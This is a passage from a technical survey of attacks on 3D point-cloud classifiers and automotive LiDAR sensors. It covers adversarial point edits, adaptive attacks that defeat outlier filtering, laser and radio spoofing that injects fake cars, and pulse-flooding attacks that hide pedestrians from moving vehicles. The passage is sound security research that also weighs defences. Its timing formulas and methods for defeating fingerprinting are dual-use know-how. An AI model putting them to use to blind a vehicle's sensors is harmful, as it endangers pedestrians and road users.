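Suppose an object has three points, A, B and C, in a row at x = 0, 1 and 2.

| Change | L2 | Hausdorff | Chamfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B moves up 0.3 and C moves up 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.083 |
| Only C moves, up 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| B and C swap places | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

L2 and Chamfer are the same in the first two rows, but Hausdorff is higher for the single point that moves further. An attack that keeps Hausdorff small therefore tends to leave fewer obvious outliers. In the last row the shape has not changed, which only Chamfer and Hausdorff reflect.

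### Success on one network, failure on others

When the program shifted existing points, it succeeded in all 2,250 attempts. According to the supplement by Xiang and colleagues, about 80% of the points moved by less than 0.005, and most of the others by no more than 0.03. On a car 4 m long, these distances would be about 1 cm and 6 cm.

To add points, the program placed new ones on top of the critical points and then shifted them. This also worked every time, with an average of 88 added points under the Hausdorff measure and 51 under Chamfer. A harder variant added one to three compact clusters of 32 points each. Three clusters succeeded in 99.3% of attempts and one cluster in 78.8%, though one cluster worked only 4% of the time for the most difficult pair of categories. In the last variant, the clusters were shaped like miniature airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the object.

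Xiang and colleagues then tested the altered files on PointNet++ and DGCNN, successors of PointNet that also compare neighbouring points. The first column of results below counts only the wrong answer the attacker chose, while the other columns count any wrong answer, which is easier to achieve.

| Attack | PointNet | PointNet, trained again | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift points | 100% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
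| Add points (Hausdorff) | 100% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Add points (Chamfer) | 100% | 7.8% | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Add three clusters | 99.3% | 48.3% | 8.9% | 16.9% |
| Add three small airplanes | 97.3% | 39.2% | 9.6% | 16.5% |

The second column is the most surprising. The network there has the same design and training data, and only its random starting weights differ, yet the shifted points almost never fool it. So an attacker would need the trained weights for this attack, and knowing which type of network a car uses would not be enough.

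Zhou and colleagues got a similar result for shifted points, with PointNet++ and DGCNN still classifying about 90% of the point clouds correctly. They got a quite different result for added points, which reduced accuracy to little more than half on both networks. The two studies used the same kind of attack, and it isn't clear why they disagree.

### Defences, and attacks that allow for them

Since many altered points stick out from the surface, an obvious defence is to delete outliers. Zhou and colleagues used a standard filter called statistical outlier removal. For each point i, it calculates the average distance dᵢ to the k nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

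dᵢ > d̄ + α·σ

where d̄ is the mean of these distances over the whole object and σ is their standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues set k to 2 and α to 1.1. If d̄ is 5 cm and σ is 1 cm, the filter deletes every point whose two nearest neighbours are more than 6.1 cm away on average. Their full defence, DUP-Net, then uses a second network to fill the surface with new points. They compared it with simply deleting 500 points at random. The table gives PointNet's accuracy.

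| Input | No defence | Random deletion | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.3% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| Points shifted | 0.7% | 64.7% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Points added (Hausdorff) | 12.7% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.7% |
| 200 points removed | 39.1% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 43.7% |

The defence looks nearly perfect against shifted points, and even deleting points at random undoes most of the damage. None of the defences helps much once the critical points are gone, because a filter cannot restore missing points and the second network can only estimate where they were.

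However, these attacks were designed without the defence in mind. Zhou and colleagues expected the filter to be hard to get around, because it makes a yes-or-no decision about each point, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) got around it in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. At each step, their program checks which points the filter would keep, treats that choice as fixed, and calculates the gradient for those points. DUP-Net's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 0%. The attack needed changes about twice as large, with a mean L2 distance of 1.62 instead of 0.77, but Sun, Koenig and colleagues say a person could hardly see them.

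An even simpler attack did almost as well, reducing DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4%. It shifted each coordinate by at most 0.01, or about 2 cm on the 4 m car, which is too little to turn many points into outliers.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues had more success with adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered examples as well as clean ones. They also replaced max pooling with a step that sorts the values and learns how to combine them, so the result depends less on a few extreme points. Accuracy under attack reached 47.0%, compared with 18.5% for adversarial training with ordinary max pooling. This is still a weak defence, but the result is more meaningful than DUP-Net's 84.5% because the attacks were designed to defeat the defence being tested.

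Attackers have since become better at avoiding outliers. According to *PWAVEP* (2026), early methods often left conspicuous points detached from the surface, while recent ones keep the surface smooth or put the distortion where it already curves sharply. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) reports an attack that still works after outliers are removed and after 500 points are randomly deleted. *APC* (2026) describes a defence that calculates a small shift for every point to cancel the attacker's. It also notes that training on one type of attack is not enough, so some defenders now mix several.

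Transfer between networks has improved but remains poor. *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports that 21.2% of its altered objects carry over from DGCNN to PointNet and 22.9% in the opposite direction. In the same tests, the rates for the 2019 attack were 9.2% and 6.8%, and the highest rate for any other competing attack in either direction was 24.8%. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) attributes the poor transfer to changes that fit one network's gradients too closely. An attacker who has the network's weights will therefore usually succeed, while one who trains a substitute network should expect to fail roughly three times out of four.

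Researchers also use such edits to test the object detectors in cars. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) adapted three of the early attack types for this purpose. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026), a software package for such tests, shifts, removes and injects points with full knowledge of the detector. It also includes a black-box attack, which tries many changes, checks the detector's output, and builds on the changes that work.

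### What a real sensor could record

Xiang and colleagues say in a footnote that how to carry out the point-adding attack in the real world "is still a question". A change to a point cloud is physically realisable if something in the world could make a real sensor record it. For a LiDAR, the change must meet at least three conditions.

#### Points lie on the sensor's rays

Since a LiDAR measures only the distance along each firing direction, the outside world can move a point only along its ray. On the roof LiDAR in Waymo's dataset, the gap of 0.1358° between neighbouring rays comes at 30 m to

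30 m × 0.1358 × π/180 = 7.1 cm

and the rows are about 17 cm apart if the beams are evenly spaced.

Suppose the attack must move one point 2 cm sideways on a car door 30 m away. The new position lies between two rays, where the LiDAR takes no measurement. Reshaping the door makes the ray stop earlier or later, but it cannot move the point sideways. Most of the shifts Xiang and colleagues found would be smaller than the gap between rays on an object this size.

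The part of a shift along the ray is possible in principle. If the shifts pointed equally in all directions, this part would make up a third of their total squared length. A 2 cm bump would shift a point 2 cm towards the sensor, but random error would often be larger than that. The small JT16 LiDAR, for example, has a typical accuracy of 3 cm.

#### Nearer surfaces hide farther ones

Adding a point to a file doesn't change the other points, whereas a real surface blocks the rays that hit it. Zhang, Panse and colleagues include this blocking in the simulated attacks of *ATLAS*. They discard a false point if it lies behind everything else on its ray. If it is the nearest point, it replaces the real points behind it, though in 1% of cases they keep one of those points as a second return.

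Under these rules, the clusters that Xiang and colleagues added would lose points. When they added three clusters, each was about 0.18 across on average, or 36 cm on the 4 m car. At 30 m, an object that size covers about five columns and two rows, so it gets around ten points instead of 32. All of them lie on the object's near side, and each one in front of the car removes a point from the car.

#### Every scan samples the surface again

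A file-level attack changes particular points. A LiDAR measures a new set of points ten times a second, and as the car moves, the LiDAR's rays strike different places on the object. To be useful, an attack therefore has to change the object's surface rather than the points from a single scan.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, recognised that sampling the surface again could undo an attack. They designed theirs, GeoA³, to preserve the local curvature of the object, partly to make the changes less visible. To see how much of an attack survives, researchers build a closed surface from the altered points and scatter new points over it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, compared GeoA³ and an earlier method, the KNN attack, with one of their own that bends the surface itself:

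| Success after new sampling | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN attack | 14.8% | 6.2% | 4.2% |
| GeoA³ | 19.7% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Surface bent directly | 90.2% | 98.0% | 59.4% |

The first two attacks succeed 100% of the time on the altered files themselves. Much of their effect disappears when the software builds the surface, because tiny shifts of single points make it rough and spiky. The test is also easier for the attacks than a LiDAR scan would be, since it still scatters 1,024 points over all sides of the object.

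Bending the surface works much better, but the bends are larger. Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed each corner of the surface to move by up to 0.1, which is 20 cm on the 4 m car. In a separate test on PointNet, the success rate was 74.1% with a limit of 0.08 but only 5.5% with a limit of 0.02. They also printed 15 of the bent objects in plastic and scanned them, and 12 still fooled PointNet. However, all 15 had already passed the resampling test, and the scanner was made for measuring objects at close range, so the result is little evidence of how the attack would work on a car 30 m away.

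### Which of these attacks still matter

Attacks that shape a solid object can meet all three conditions. To design the object, software traces each ray to the first surface it hits, as in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025), and adjusts the shape until the detector fails. This gives the attacker less freedom than editing a file does, as *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out, but it has worked. For example, *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) presents an object for a car's roof that hides the car from LiDAR detectors.

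A laser aimed at the sensor is different because it can change the measured distance on each ray without any surface being there. Smoothness and resampling therefore matter less, but the points still have to lie on the rays. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) applies this rule to recorded driving scenes, using a program that only removes points or moves them along their rays. The program divides each car into vertical slices one degree wide and uses gradients to work out which slices usually matter most to a detector. For cars 5 to 8 m away, attacking the most important slices first made PointPillars miss every car after 30 slices, compared with 50 when the slices were chosen at random. This is a simulation, and You and colleagues did not try to imitate any particular laser device, but it shows that knowledge gained from files can make a physical attack more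 efficient.

The original attacks are still relevant if an attacker can write to the data, for instance through malicious software in the sensor or the car's computer. None of the three conditions directly limits such an attacker. But an attacker with that much access doesn't need subtle changes to fool the detector, and could simply delete every point on a pedestrian. Small shifts are useful only if a person or a program checks the data for tampering, and a program that has the firing directions could detect many of them. A sideways shift of 2 cm at 30 m puts a point 0.04° off its ray, more than a quarter of the way to the next ray. Many LiDARs also send their raw data as one distance per firing direction, a format that cannot record sideways shifts.

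## Making a LiDAR report vehicles that are not there

A laser aimed at a LiDAR can add points to the scan without anyone touching the car or its software. Researchers could place about ten false points at a time in 2017 and more than 6,000 by 2023, enough to imitate a complete car. Nearly all of this work used one sensor, Velodyne's VLP-16 from 2016, which fires in a fixed pattern. Many newer LiDARs vary their firing, which changes the results a great deal.

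### Relaying the LiDAR's own pulses

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015), described the earliest attack, which didn't depend on the firing pattern. The target was an ibeo LUX 3, a car LiDAR with a range of 200 m, in a laboratory with a wall 1 m in front of it. A light detector picked up the LiDAR's pulse and triggered a laser that fired back. The LiDAR then showed objects at 20 m and 50 m. Petit and colleagues could choose the distance by delaying the laser, and by firing it several times they produced copies of the wall at 40, 50 and 70 m.

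The LUX 3's built-in tracking software labelled the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars. However, it gave one copy three different identity numbers in under half a second, so it wasn't following the copy as a single object. A tracker that requires several matching detections might never have reported the copy.

Petit and colleagues couldn't make a false object appear nearer than 20 m. They attributed this to a 64-nanosecond delay in their cables and circuits, although by d = c·t/2 that accounts for only about 10 m. Faster electronics would have helped a little, but even an instant reply signal would arrive no earlier than an echo from the attacker's own position. The false car would therefore appear no closer than the attacker's vehicle, and would hardly matter because that vehicle would already be the nearest obstacle.

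### Firing before the LiDAR does

Suppose the attacker is at distance s from the LiDAR and wants a false point at distance l. After detecting a pulse, the attacker has to wait for

delay = 2(l − s)/c

For a false point at 10 m and an attacker at 50 m, the delay is −267 nanoseconds, which means the attacker would have to send the false echo before the LiDAR's pulse arrives. If the LiDAR fires at a fixed interval T, the attacker can instead detect one pulse and wait T − 267 nanoseconds to send a false echo for the next. On the VLP-16, each laser fires about every 55 microseconds, which leaves plenty of time.

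In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) placed a laser 12 m from a VLP-16 LiDAR and made false points appear between the two. They never got more than ten points at once, all in one row about 2° wide, because the VLP-16 rotates and registered their laser only while facing it. At 55 m, a row 2° wide spans 1.9 m, about the width of a car, but they did not test whether an object detector would report a car from a single row of points.

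A laser normally affects only the part of the scan that lies in its direction. But when Shin and colleagues shone a strong continuous laser at the VLP-16's curved cover from an angle, random false points appeared in other directions, probably because the glass bent or reflected the light. An attacker in the next lane might use this to put false points straight ahead of the victim, but the researchers had no pulsed laser strong enough to test this.

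Both teams saw that the attack would fail if the LiDAR fired at unpredictable times. Petit and colleagues also suggested occasionally skipping a pulse, since an echo that arrives when the LiDAR hasn't fired would reveal the attack. Shin and colleagues thought that slightly varying the firing interval offered the best protection relative to its drawbacks, because it barely affects the scan. Manufacturers were soon selling LiDARs that varied their firing intervals.

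### Making a few points pass for a car

A real car just ahead of a VLP-16 LiDAR produces about 2,000 points across 15° of the scan. Attackers who could inject only a small fraction of that number needed a detector that would report a car from far fewer points.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, first repeated Shin's experiment with faster equipment. Shin's laser could answer only one in every 32 of the VLP-16's pulses, while theirs could keep up with all 16 of its beams. They chose the VLP-16 partly because it works with Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Their white-box method, Adv-LiDAR, uses the detector's weights to find a small arrangement of points that it will mistake for a vehicle. About 60 points were enough. (*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*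 (2021) puts the number of points at up to 100.)

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, made detectors report nonexistent vehicles without access to the detectors' weights. Real cars that are far away or partly hidden return few points, so a detector must accept sparse patterns to find them. The attack copies such a pattern, using up to 200 points, and places it close to the victim.

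The same paper proposed a defence, CARLO, which checks whether a detected car blocks the view as a solid object would. If a car should have 2,000 points and the attacker supplies 200, nine out of ten rays still pass through the space where the car appears to be and hit the road or buildings behind it. A real car with so few points would be far away or have something in front of it. CARLO rejects detected boxes that don't fit these patterns. It needs only one scan, but it relies on the attacker being unable to fill in the whole car.

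The 2023 attack PLA-LiDAR overcame that limit. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), it can replay, point by point, a recording of a real object made with the same model of LiDAR as the victim's, or compute a pattern to suit the detector. Its creators reported injecting up to 4,200 points and tested two LiDARs, the VLP-16 and RoboSense's RS-16. Such counts depend on how fast the LiDAR turns, because it takes more measurements in a slower turn.

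### Nine LiDARs, and one that accepts any pattern

All these attacks assume that the attacker can put points where the plan requires, but nobody had measured how well this works until *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, by Takami Sato, Yuki Hayakawa and colleagues. The paper also tested whether the attacks carry over to other LiDARs. It covered three first-generation Velodynes and six new-generation LiDARs from different makers, all released between 2016 and 2021.

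Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues showed that the VLP-16 is more vulnerable than earlier work had found. With a better-focused beam and more precise timing, they injected 6,131 to 6,575 points indoors and 6,514 to 7,950 outdoors in daylight. In one indoor test, the false points covered 82.7° of the scan. At a typical spacing of 0.2°, the VLP-16 takes about 6,600 measurements in that sector, and the attack replaced 98.5% of them. An earlier team had reported that sunlight and distance sharply reduce the number of injected points. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found little sign of this and suspect that the earlier team's beam was spreading out, but they measured only at distances from 2 to 10 m.

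They could also choose the shape, and produced lettering, a person and a car. The points were misplaced along the LiDAR's rays in two ways. Within one scan, individual points were off by about 10 cm (one standard deviation), which corresponds to a timing error of 0.7 nanoseconds. From one scan to the next, the whole pattern moved back and forth by about 35 cm, which corresponds to 2.3 nanoseconds.

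With errors of this size, a car several metres long still looks like a car. The simple tracker published with Waymo's dataset would follow a false pedestrian less reliably, because it matches a 90 cm box only if the box appears within 30 cm of its predicted position. If the errors follow a bell curve and the prediction is exact, the box would fall outside that range in about four scans out of ten.

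So attackers can place a chosen pattern on the VLP-16, as assumed. Contrary to the other assumption, they don't need a weakness in the detector, because 6,000 points are more than enough for a complete car. The attack also undermines CARLO on the VLP-16, because the attacker can replace every ray that would have passed through the false car.

The chosen patterns failed on the other LiDARs. The table's counts for the two Velodynes come from synchronised attacks. For the rest, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues fired rapid pulses without synchronisation and counted the false points wherever they landed.

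| LiDAR | Year | Obstacle to the attacker | False points | Chosen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | 2016 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | 2017 | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No, points come in pairs |
| Ouster OS1-32 | 2019 | Timing randomisation | 28 | No |
| Intel RealSense L515 | 2019 | Timing randomisation | 321 | No |
| Livox Horizon | 2020 | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | No |
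| Hesai XT32 | 2020 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |
| RoboSense Helios | 2021 | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | No |

An attacker can have trouble controlling the false points even on an unprotected LiDAR such as the VLP-32c. The attacker's beam covers two receivers at once, so a pulse meant for one also reaches the other and creates a second point at the same distance.

The Ouster's count is low mainly because it uses an unusual wavelength, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues could not buy a strong enough laser to match. Its timing contributed little. The wavelength would stop protecting the Ouster if such lasers became common. The L515 also uses an unusual wavelength but has no filter to block other wavelengths, so an ordinary laser worked on it.

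### How timing randomisation scatters a false car

Suppose again that an attacker wants a point at 10 m, so the attacker's light has to arrive 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. If the LiDAR fires 50 nanoseconds later than expected, the light arrives after only 17 nanoseconds and the point lands at 2.5 m. If it fires 100 nanoseconds late, the light arrives too early to count as an echo of that pulse. If it fires 100 nanoseconds early, the point lands at 25 m. The shift differs for each pulse, so the points of a false car scatter along their rays.

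Manufacturers don't publish how much the firing varies, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured it with a light detector. They converted the variation to distance and got a typical error of 1.5 m for the Helios, 7.5 m for the L515, 26 m for the Horizon, 33 m for the OS1-32 and 110 m for the Leddar Pixell, a flash LiDAR. The firing intervals they list suggest errors only about half as large. That makes little difference for the Pixell, but it could matter for the Helios, because a car would be much easier to recognise with an error of 75 cm.

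They then simulated the effect on object detectors by inserting a car into a recorded street scene at 15 distances from 0 to 14 m and moving its points by random amounts to match each LiDAR. An attack counted as successful if the detector drew any box that overlapped the false car, which is a generous test. Five detector designs trained on the same data detected the car in 80 to 100% of attempts when the LiDAR did not randomise its timing, and their averages fell to between 16 and 34% when it did.

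The training data affected the success rate more than the model's design did. The next table shows the success rate against PointPillars when trained on each of five driving datasets. The last row is for Baidu's private Apollo data.

| Training data | VLP-16 (no randomisation) | Helios | L515 | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 2% | 0% | 39% |
| Lyft | 100% | 100% | 60% | 96% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
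| Waymo | 100% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Apollo | 88% | 48% | 0% | 0% |

The detector trained on nuScenes reported a car every time, however widely the points were scattered. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that it and the Lyft version could recognise a car from as few as ten of its points. This helps them find real cars that are mostly hidden, but it also makes them easy to fool. Timing randomisation stops the attacker from controlling the shape of the points, but whether a detector reports a shapeless cloud as a car still depends on its training. A section below covers a later test of nine detectors that looks at this with newer designs.

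Pulse fingerprinting was less effective against false cars. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement, and the gap between them is probably the fingerprint. Random pulses sometimes match the gap by chance, which explains the 113 false points. In the simulation, keeping only a random 100 points of the false car reduced the success rate by just 3% on average. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can place those 100 points as planned, which the team did not show on a real XT32.

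A more complicated fingerprint would need more pulses, and eye-safety rules limit their total energy. With four pulses instead of one, each would have a quarter of the energy, and since the echo weakens with the square of the distance, the range would fall by about half. Timing randomisation doesn't have this drawback, so Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs, with the timing varied as much as possible.

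### Radio waves instead of light

A LiDAR's wires and circuit boards can act as antennas. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used this to attack five LiDARs with radio waves. A strong radio signal adds voltage to the wires behind the light detector, so the electronics can register an echo when no light has arrived.

To control the points, Jin and colleagues shaped the radio signal into pulses that resembled echoes, and used a light detector to synchronise them with the LiDAR's firing. They injected more than 16,000 points on the VLP-16, which would be more than half of the roughly 30,000 measurements it takes per turn at ten turns a second. The points formed a wall almost all the way round the sensor. Radio waves can get in from any side, whereas a laser reaches the receiver only while the receiver faces roughly the right way. Jin and colleagues describe their result as five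 times the best laser attack, which they put at under 3,000 points. It is about two and a half times the 6,500 or more points in the nine-LiDAR study.

They also drew the outline of a pedestrian in the scans of the VLP-16 and the RS-16. The RS-16 result is surprising because they list that model as having timing randomisation, which should have scattered the points. They don't report how much its firing times vary, and the variation may be too small to prevent the attack. If so, a LiDAR with timing randomisation can still be vulnerable to placed points.

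They did not report placed points on the other three models, RoboSense's RS-Bpearl, RS-M1 and RS-M1P. Their other attacks are simpler and worked on more sensors:

- **Shifting points.** A weaker signal disturbed the timing of real echoes and moved points by up to 10 cm on four of the five LiDARs. In simulations this did little harm, and five detectors kept more than 92% of their average precision.
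- **Removing points.** This worked on all five. It erased the whole scan on the VLP-16 and RS-16, and part of it on the others.
- **Switching the LiDAR off.** The VLP-16 and RS-M1 shut down and needed a restart, but only with the antenna within 30 cm of one and 50 cm of the other.

The removal of points has two causes, which Jin and colleagues separated by slowly turning the signal down. At some frequencies the points came back gradually, which suggests that the signal had been drowning out the real echoes. At others they all returned at once. There the radio waves had disturbed the VLP-16's internal monitoring, so that its reading of a temperature of about 40 °C jumped between −200 and 150 °C. The LiDAR seems to have registered a fault and discarded its measurements. The shutdown works similarly, through the sensor that monitors the motor's speed.

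Radio attacks need little aim, since an antenna at a distance of 1 m could point 35° to the side and still hide a car. Their range reached only 5.5 m, while Jin and colleagues report more than 30 m for laser attacks. In tests against a VLP-16 on a car moving at under 10 km/h, the radio attack hid the attacking car from the detector in 87% of 500 scans when that car drove close to the victim, and in 84% of 200 scans when it stood at the roadside. The attack hasn't been tested on a commercial self-driving car, which has other sensors and safety systems to fall back on.

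### Which results apply to LiDARs sold today

The evidence that an attacker can place a complete, recognisable car comes mainly from the VLP-16. Robots or test vehicles that still use one should be considered vulnerable to this attack, at least over the short distances in these tests. For LiDARs with strong timing randomisation, the realistic threat from a laser is a cloud of randomly placed points. The randomisation stops the attacker from arranging false points but doesn't keep them out of the data, and the Horizon recorded over 19,000 of them.

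A buyer can't easily tell how strong the randomisation is, because data sheets don't include it. The newest of the nine LiDARs dates from 2021, and the study did not cover Waymo's own sensors or models that use the longer 1,550-nanometre wavelength. It also did not cover aiming at a moving car, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later studied at high speed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Of the radio results, those for the RS-M1 and RS-M1P are the most relevant to current cars, because both are in production vehicles. The attacks on these two removed or shifted points, but none placed a false object.

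Chip designers are still improving the defences. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a LiDAR that marks each shot at random, so even an attacker who knows the design can't predict the marking. The design is no longer aimed mainly at preventing false cars. An attacker who floods the sensor with rapid pulses doesn't need to predict anything, and *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that neither timing randomisation nor current fingerprinting is enough to keep pedestrians from disappearing. You et al. point out that hiding a real object is more likely to cause a fatal crash than inventing a false one.

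## Hiding a pedestrian from a LiDAR on a moving car

Hiding a pedestrian doesn't require arranging points into a convincing shape, so removal attacks also work on many LiDARs that would scramble the points of a fake car. The earliest method overloads the receiver. A later one moves points so close to the sensor that software discards them. A third floods the LiDAR with rapid pulses, and it is the one researchers have since tried on a car moving at 60 km/h.

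### Overloading the receiver

A light detector doesn't register light that is too dim, and above a certain brightness its output hardly changes as more light arrives. In 2017 Shin and colleagues used a strong continuous laser to push the VLP-16's receiver past that brightness, so the faint echo of a real object no longer measurably changed its output. The sensor then detected nothing in the laser's direction, whereas a weak laser only created random false points.

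The width of the blank sector depends on how wide an angle the receiver collects light from. In theory this angle could be tiny, because an echo from 100 m returns within 0.67 microseconds, and even at 20 turns a second the VLP-16 rotates only 0.0048° in that time. Real receivers accept light from a much wider angle, which makes them easier to blind.

Still, the demonstration hid only a 41 by 42 cm metal plate, for less than four seconds. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* estimates that overloading needs about ten times as much average power as rapid pulses to achieve a similar effect, and its authors knew of no publicly available laser diode that could supply it.

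### Moving points inside the minimum range

LiDARs usually report the strongest return and discard points that are too close. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2023) exploited both behaviors in *You Can't See Me*. Their laser sent a strong false echo almost immediately after each pulse from a VLP-16 LiDAR. The LiDAR recorded a point next to its own housing instead of the pedestrian, then discarded that point as too close.

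The driving software often discards more points than the sensor does. The VLP-16 drops points within 40 cm, while Baidu's Apollo drops all points within 90 cm of this LiDAR. Since d = c·t/2, a false echo appears within 90 cm if it arrives within 6 nanoseconds of the LiDAR's pulse. The echo can arrive at any moment in that window, because the software discards all the resulting points. The attacker still has to predict when the LiDAR fires, so randomising the pulse timing defeats this method.

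Indoors, Cao and colleagues reliably removed every point in a sector 45° wide. They also simulated the attack on 200 recorded cars and pedestrians to find out how wide a sector they needed to remove. Removing all of a pedestrian's points needed a sector of 8°, but Apollo's detector stopped detecting the pedestrian at 3° and PointPillars at 2°.

CARLO, the defence against false cars that checks how many rays pass through a detected object, made hiding slightly easier. When a few points of a real car remained, CARLO sometimes classified them as fake and deleted the detection. With CARLO, the sector needed to hide a car from PointPillars shrank from 8.8° to 8.0° on average.

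In a road test, Cao and colleagues drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 m away, with the laser to one side. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time. Most of the failures came from imprecise aiming. In a separate simulation, a car running Apollo hit obstacles that were hidden for only 40% of the drive, because it accelerated to 32 km/h when it should have been slowing down. The simulation assumed every point in the attacked sector disappeared.

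### Flooding the LiDAR with pulses

The nine-LiDAR study introduced a removal attack that needs no synchronisation with the LiDAR. The attacker sends pulses so rapidly that some arrive during every measurement, so randomising the LiDAR's firing times doesn't prevent the attack. The LiDAR usually picks the strongest peak, which is one of the attacker's, and calculates a distance from whatever time that pulse happened to arrive. This distance differs from one ray to the next, so the pedestrian's points scatter along their rays.

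In the study, the attack removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 m, enough to hide five cars.

Software cannot move the scattered points back to their true positions once the LiDAR has recorded them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* reports a test of the outlier filter that undoes many attacks on data files. The filter deleted some of the noise, but the objects stayed missing because their true distances were no longer in the data.

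### Why pulse fingerprinting was not enough

With pulse fingerprinting, a LiDAR such as Hesai's XT32 varies the gap between the two pulses of each measurement. If the gap is 300 nanoseconds, the LiDAR looks for two echoes about 300 nanoseconds apart and ignores other light. The original rapid-pulse attack succeeded only 2.1% of the time against this defense.

The weakness is that the LiDAR must allow for small timing errors. Among many rapid pulses, two may have nearly the right gap by chance. Sato and colleagues, in their 2025 study of moving cars, describe the attacker's chance in an ideal case as

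chance of a match = (timing error the LiDAR tolerates) / (gap between attack pulses)

up to a maximum of 1. If the attack pulses are ten times as far apart as the tolerance, about one measurement in ten goes wrong. If they are closer together than the tolerance, every measurement does.

Sending pulses at a higher rate overheats the attacker's laser and weakens each pulse, so the LiDAR registers the real echo instead. Sato and colleagues avoided this by firing only while the LiDAR was scanning the object they wanted to hide, which let the laser cool for the rest of each rotation. The attack is therefore grey-box, because the attacker needs to know roughly where the LiDAR is pointing but not exactly when it fires each pulse.

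In an indoor test at a distance of 2 m, on a sector 20° wide and 16° high, the new attack removed all the points on Hesai's AT128, a car LiDAR, and 96% on the XT32. The original attack removed at most 20% on either. Widening the sector to 60° reduced removal to 90% on the AT128 and 38% on the XT32, because the laser had less time to cool. Outdoors, with everything stationary, the new attack hid a car 12 m from the XT32 in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

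Fingerprints differ in strength. The Livox Mid-360 also has one, but the original attack was already fast enough to remove all the sensor's points in a 20° sector.

### The test at 60 km/h

Until this study, nobody had shown a laser removal attack on a car moving faster than about 5 km/h. One difficulty is aiming, because at 100 m an error of 1° puts the beam 1.7 m to the side of a sensor the size of a large mug. Earlier researchers had trained a program to recognise the LiDAR's shape in camera images, but this method failed at 10 m when Sato's team tried it. The team instead used an infrared camera, which detects the laser light that every LiDAR must emit, and could follow the car from 110 m.

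Sato and colleagues ran the test on a flat, straight private road. A person drove the car, which carried the LiDAR on its roof, towards a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane. The laser stood at the roadside, 10 m from the pedestrian. They made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and measured the results from 70 m onwards, once the car had reached the intended speed.

The study tested attacks on two LiDARs. The Livox Horizon randomises its timing but has no fingerprinting, and its data went to the manufacturer's own object detector. The AT128 has fingerprinting, and its data went to the version of PointPillars used in Apollo. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian. The figures under attack are for 60 km/h, and the study does not split the figures without an attack by speed.

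| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attacked | AT128, no attack | AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Horizon results, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 m when there was no attack, but under attack it almost never did until the car was within 20 m. At 20 to 30 m, the attack succeeded in 96 to 100% of cases at every speed tested.

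Each figure is based on few scans, though. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so at ten scans a second, four runs give about 24 scans for each row of the table. A figure of 96% would then mean that the attack failed in one scan.

Sato and colleagues estimate that the Horizon's detector reliably missed the pedestrian only when at least 95% of the pedestrian's points were gone. At 10 to 20 m, the attack removed 93% of the points, and the detector still found the pedestrian in 15% of cases.

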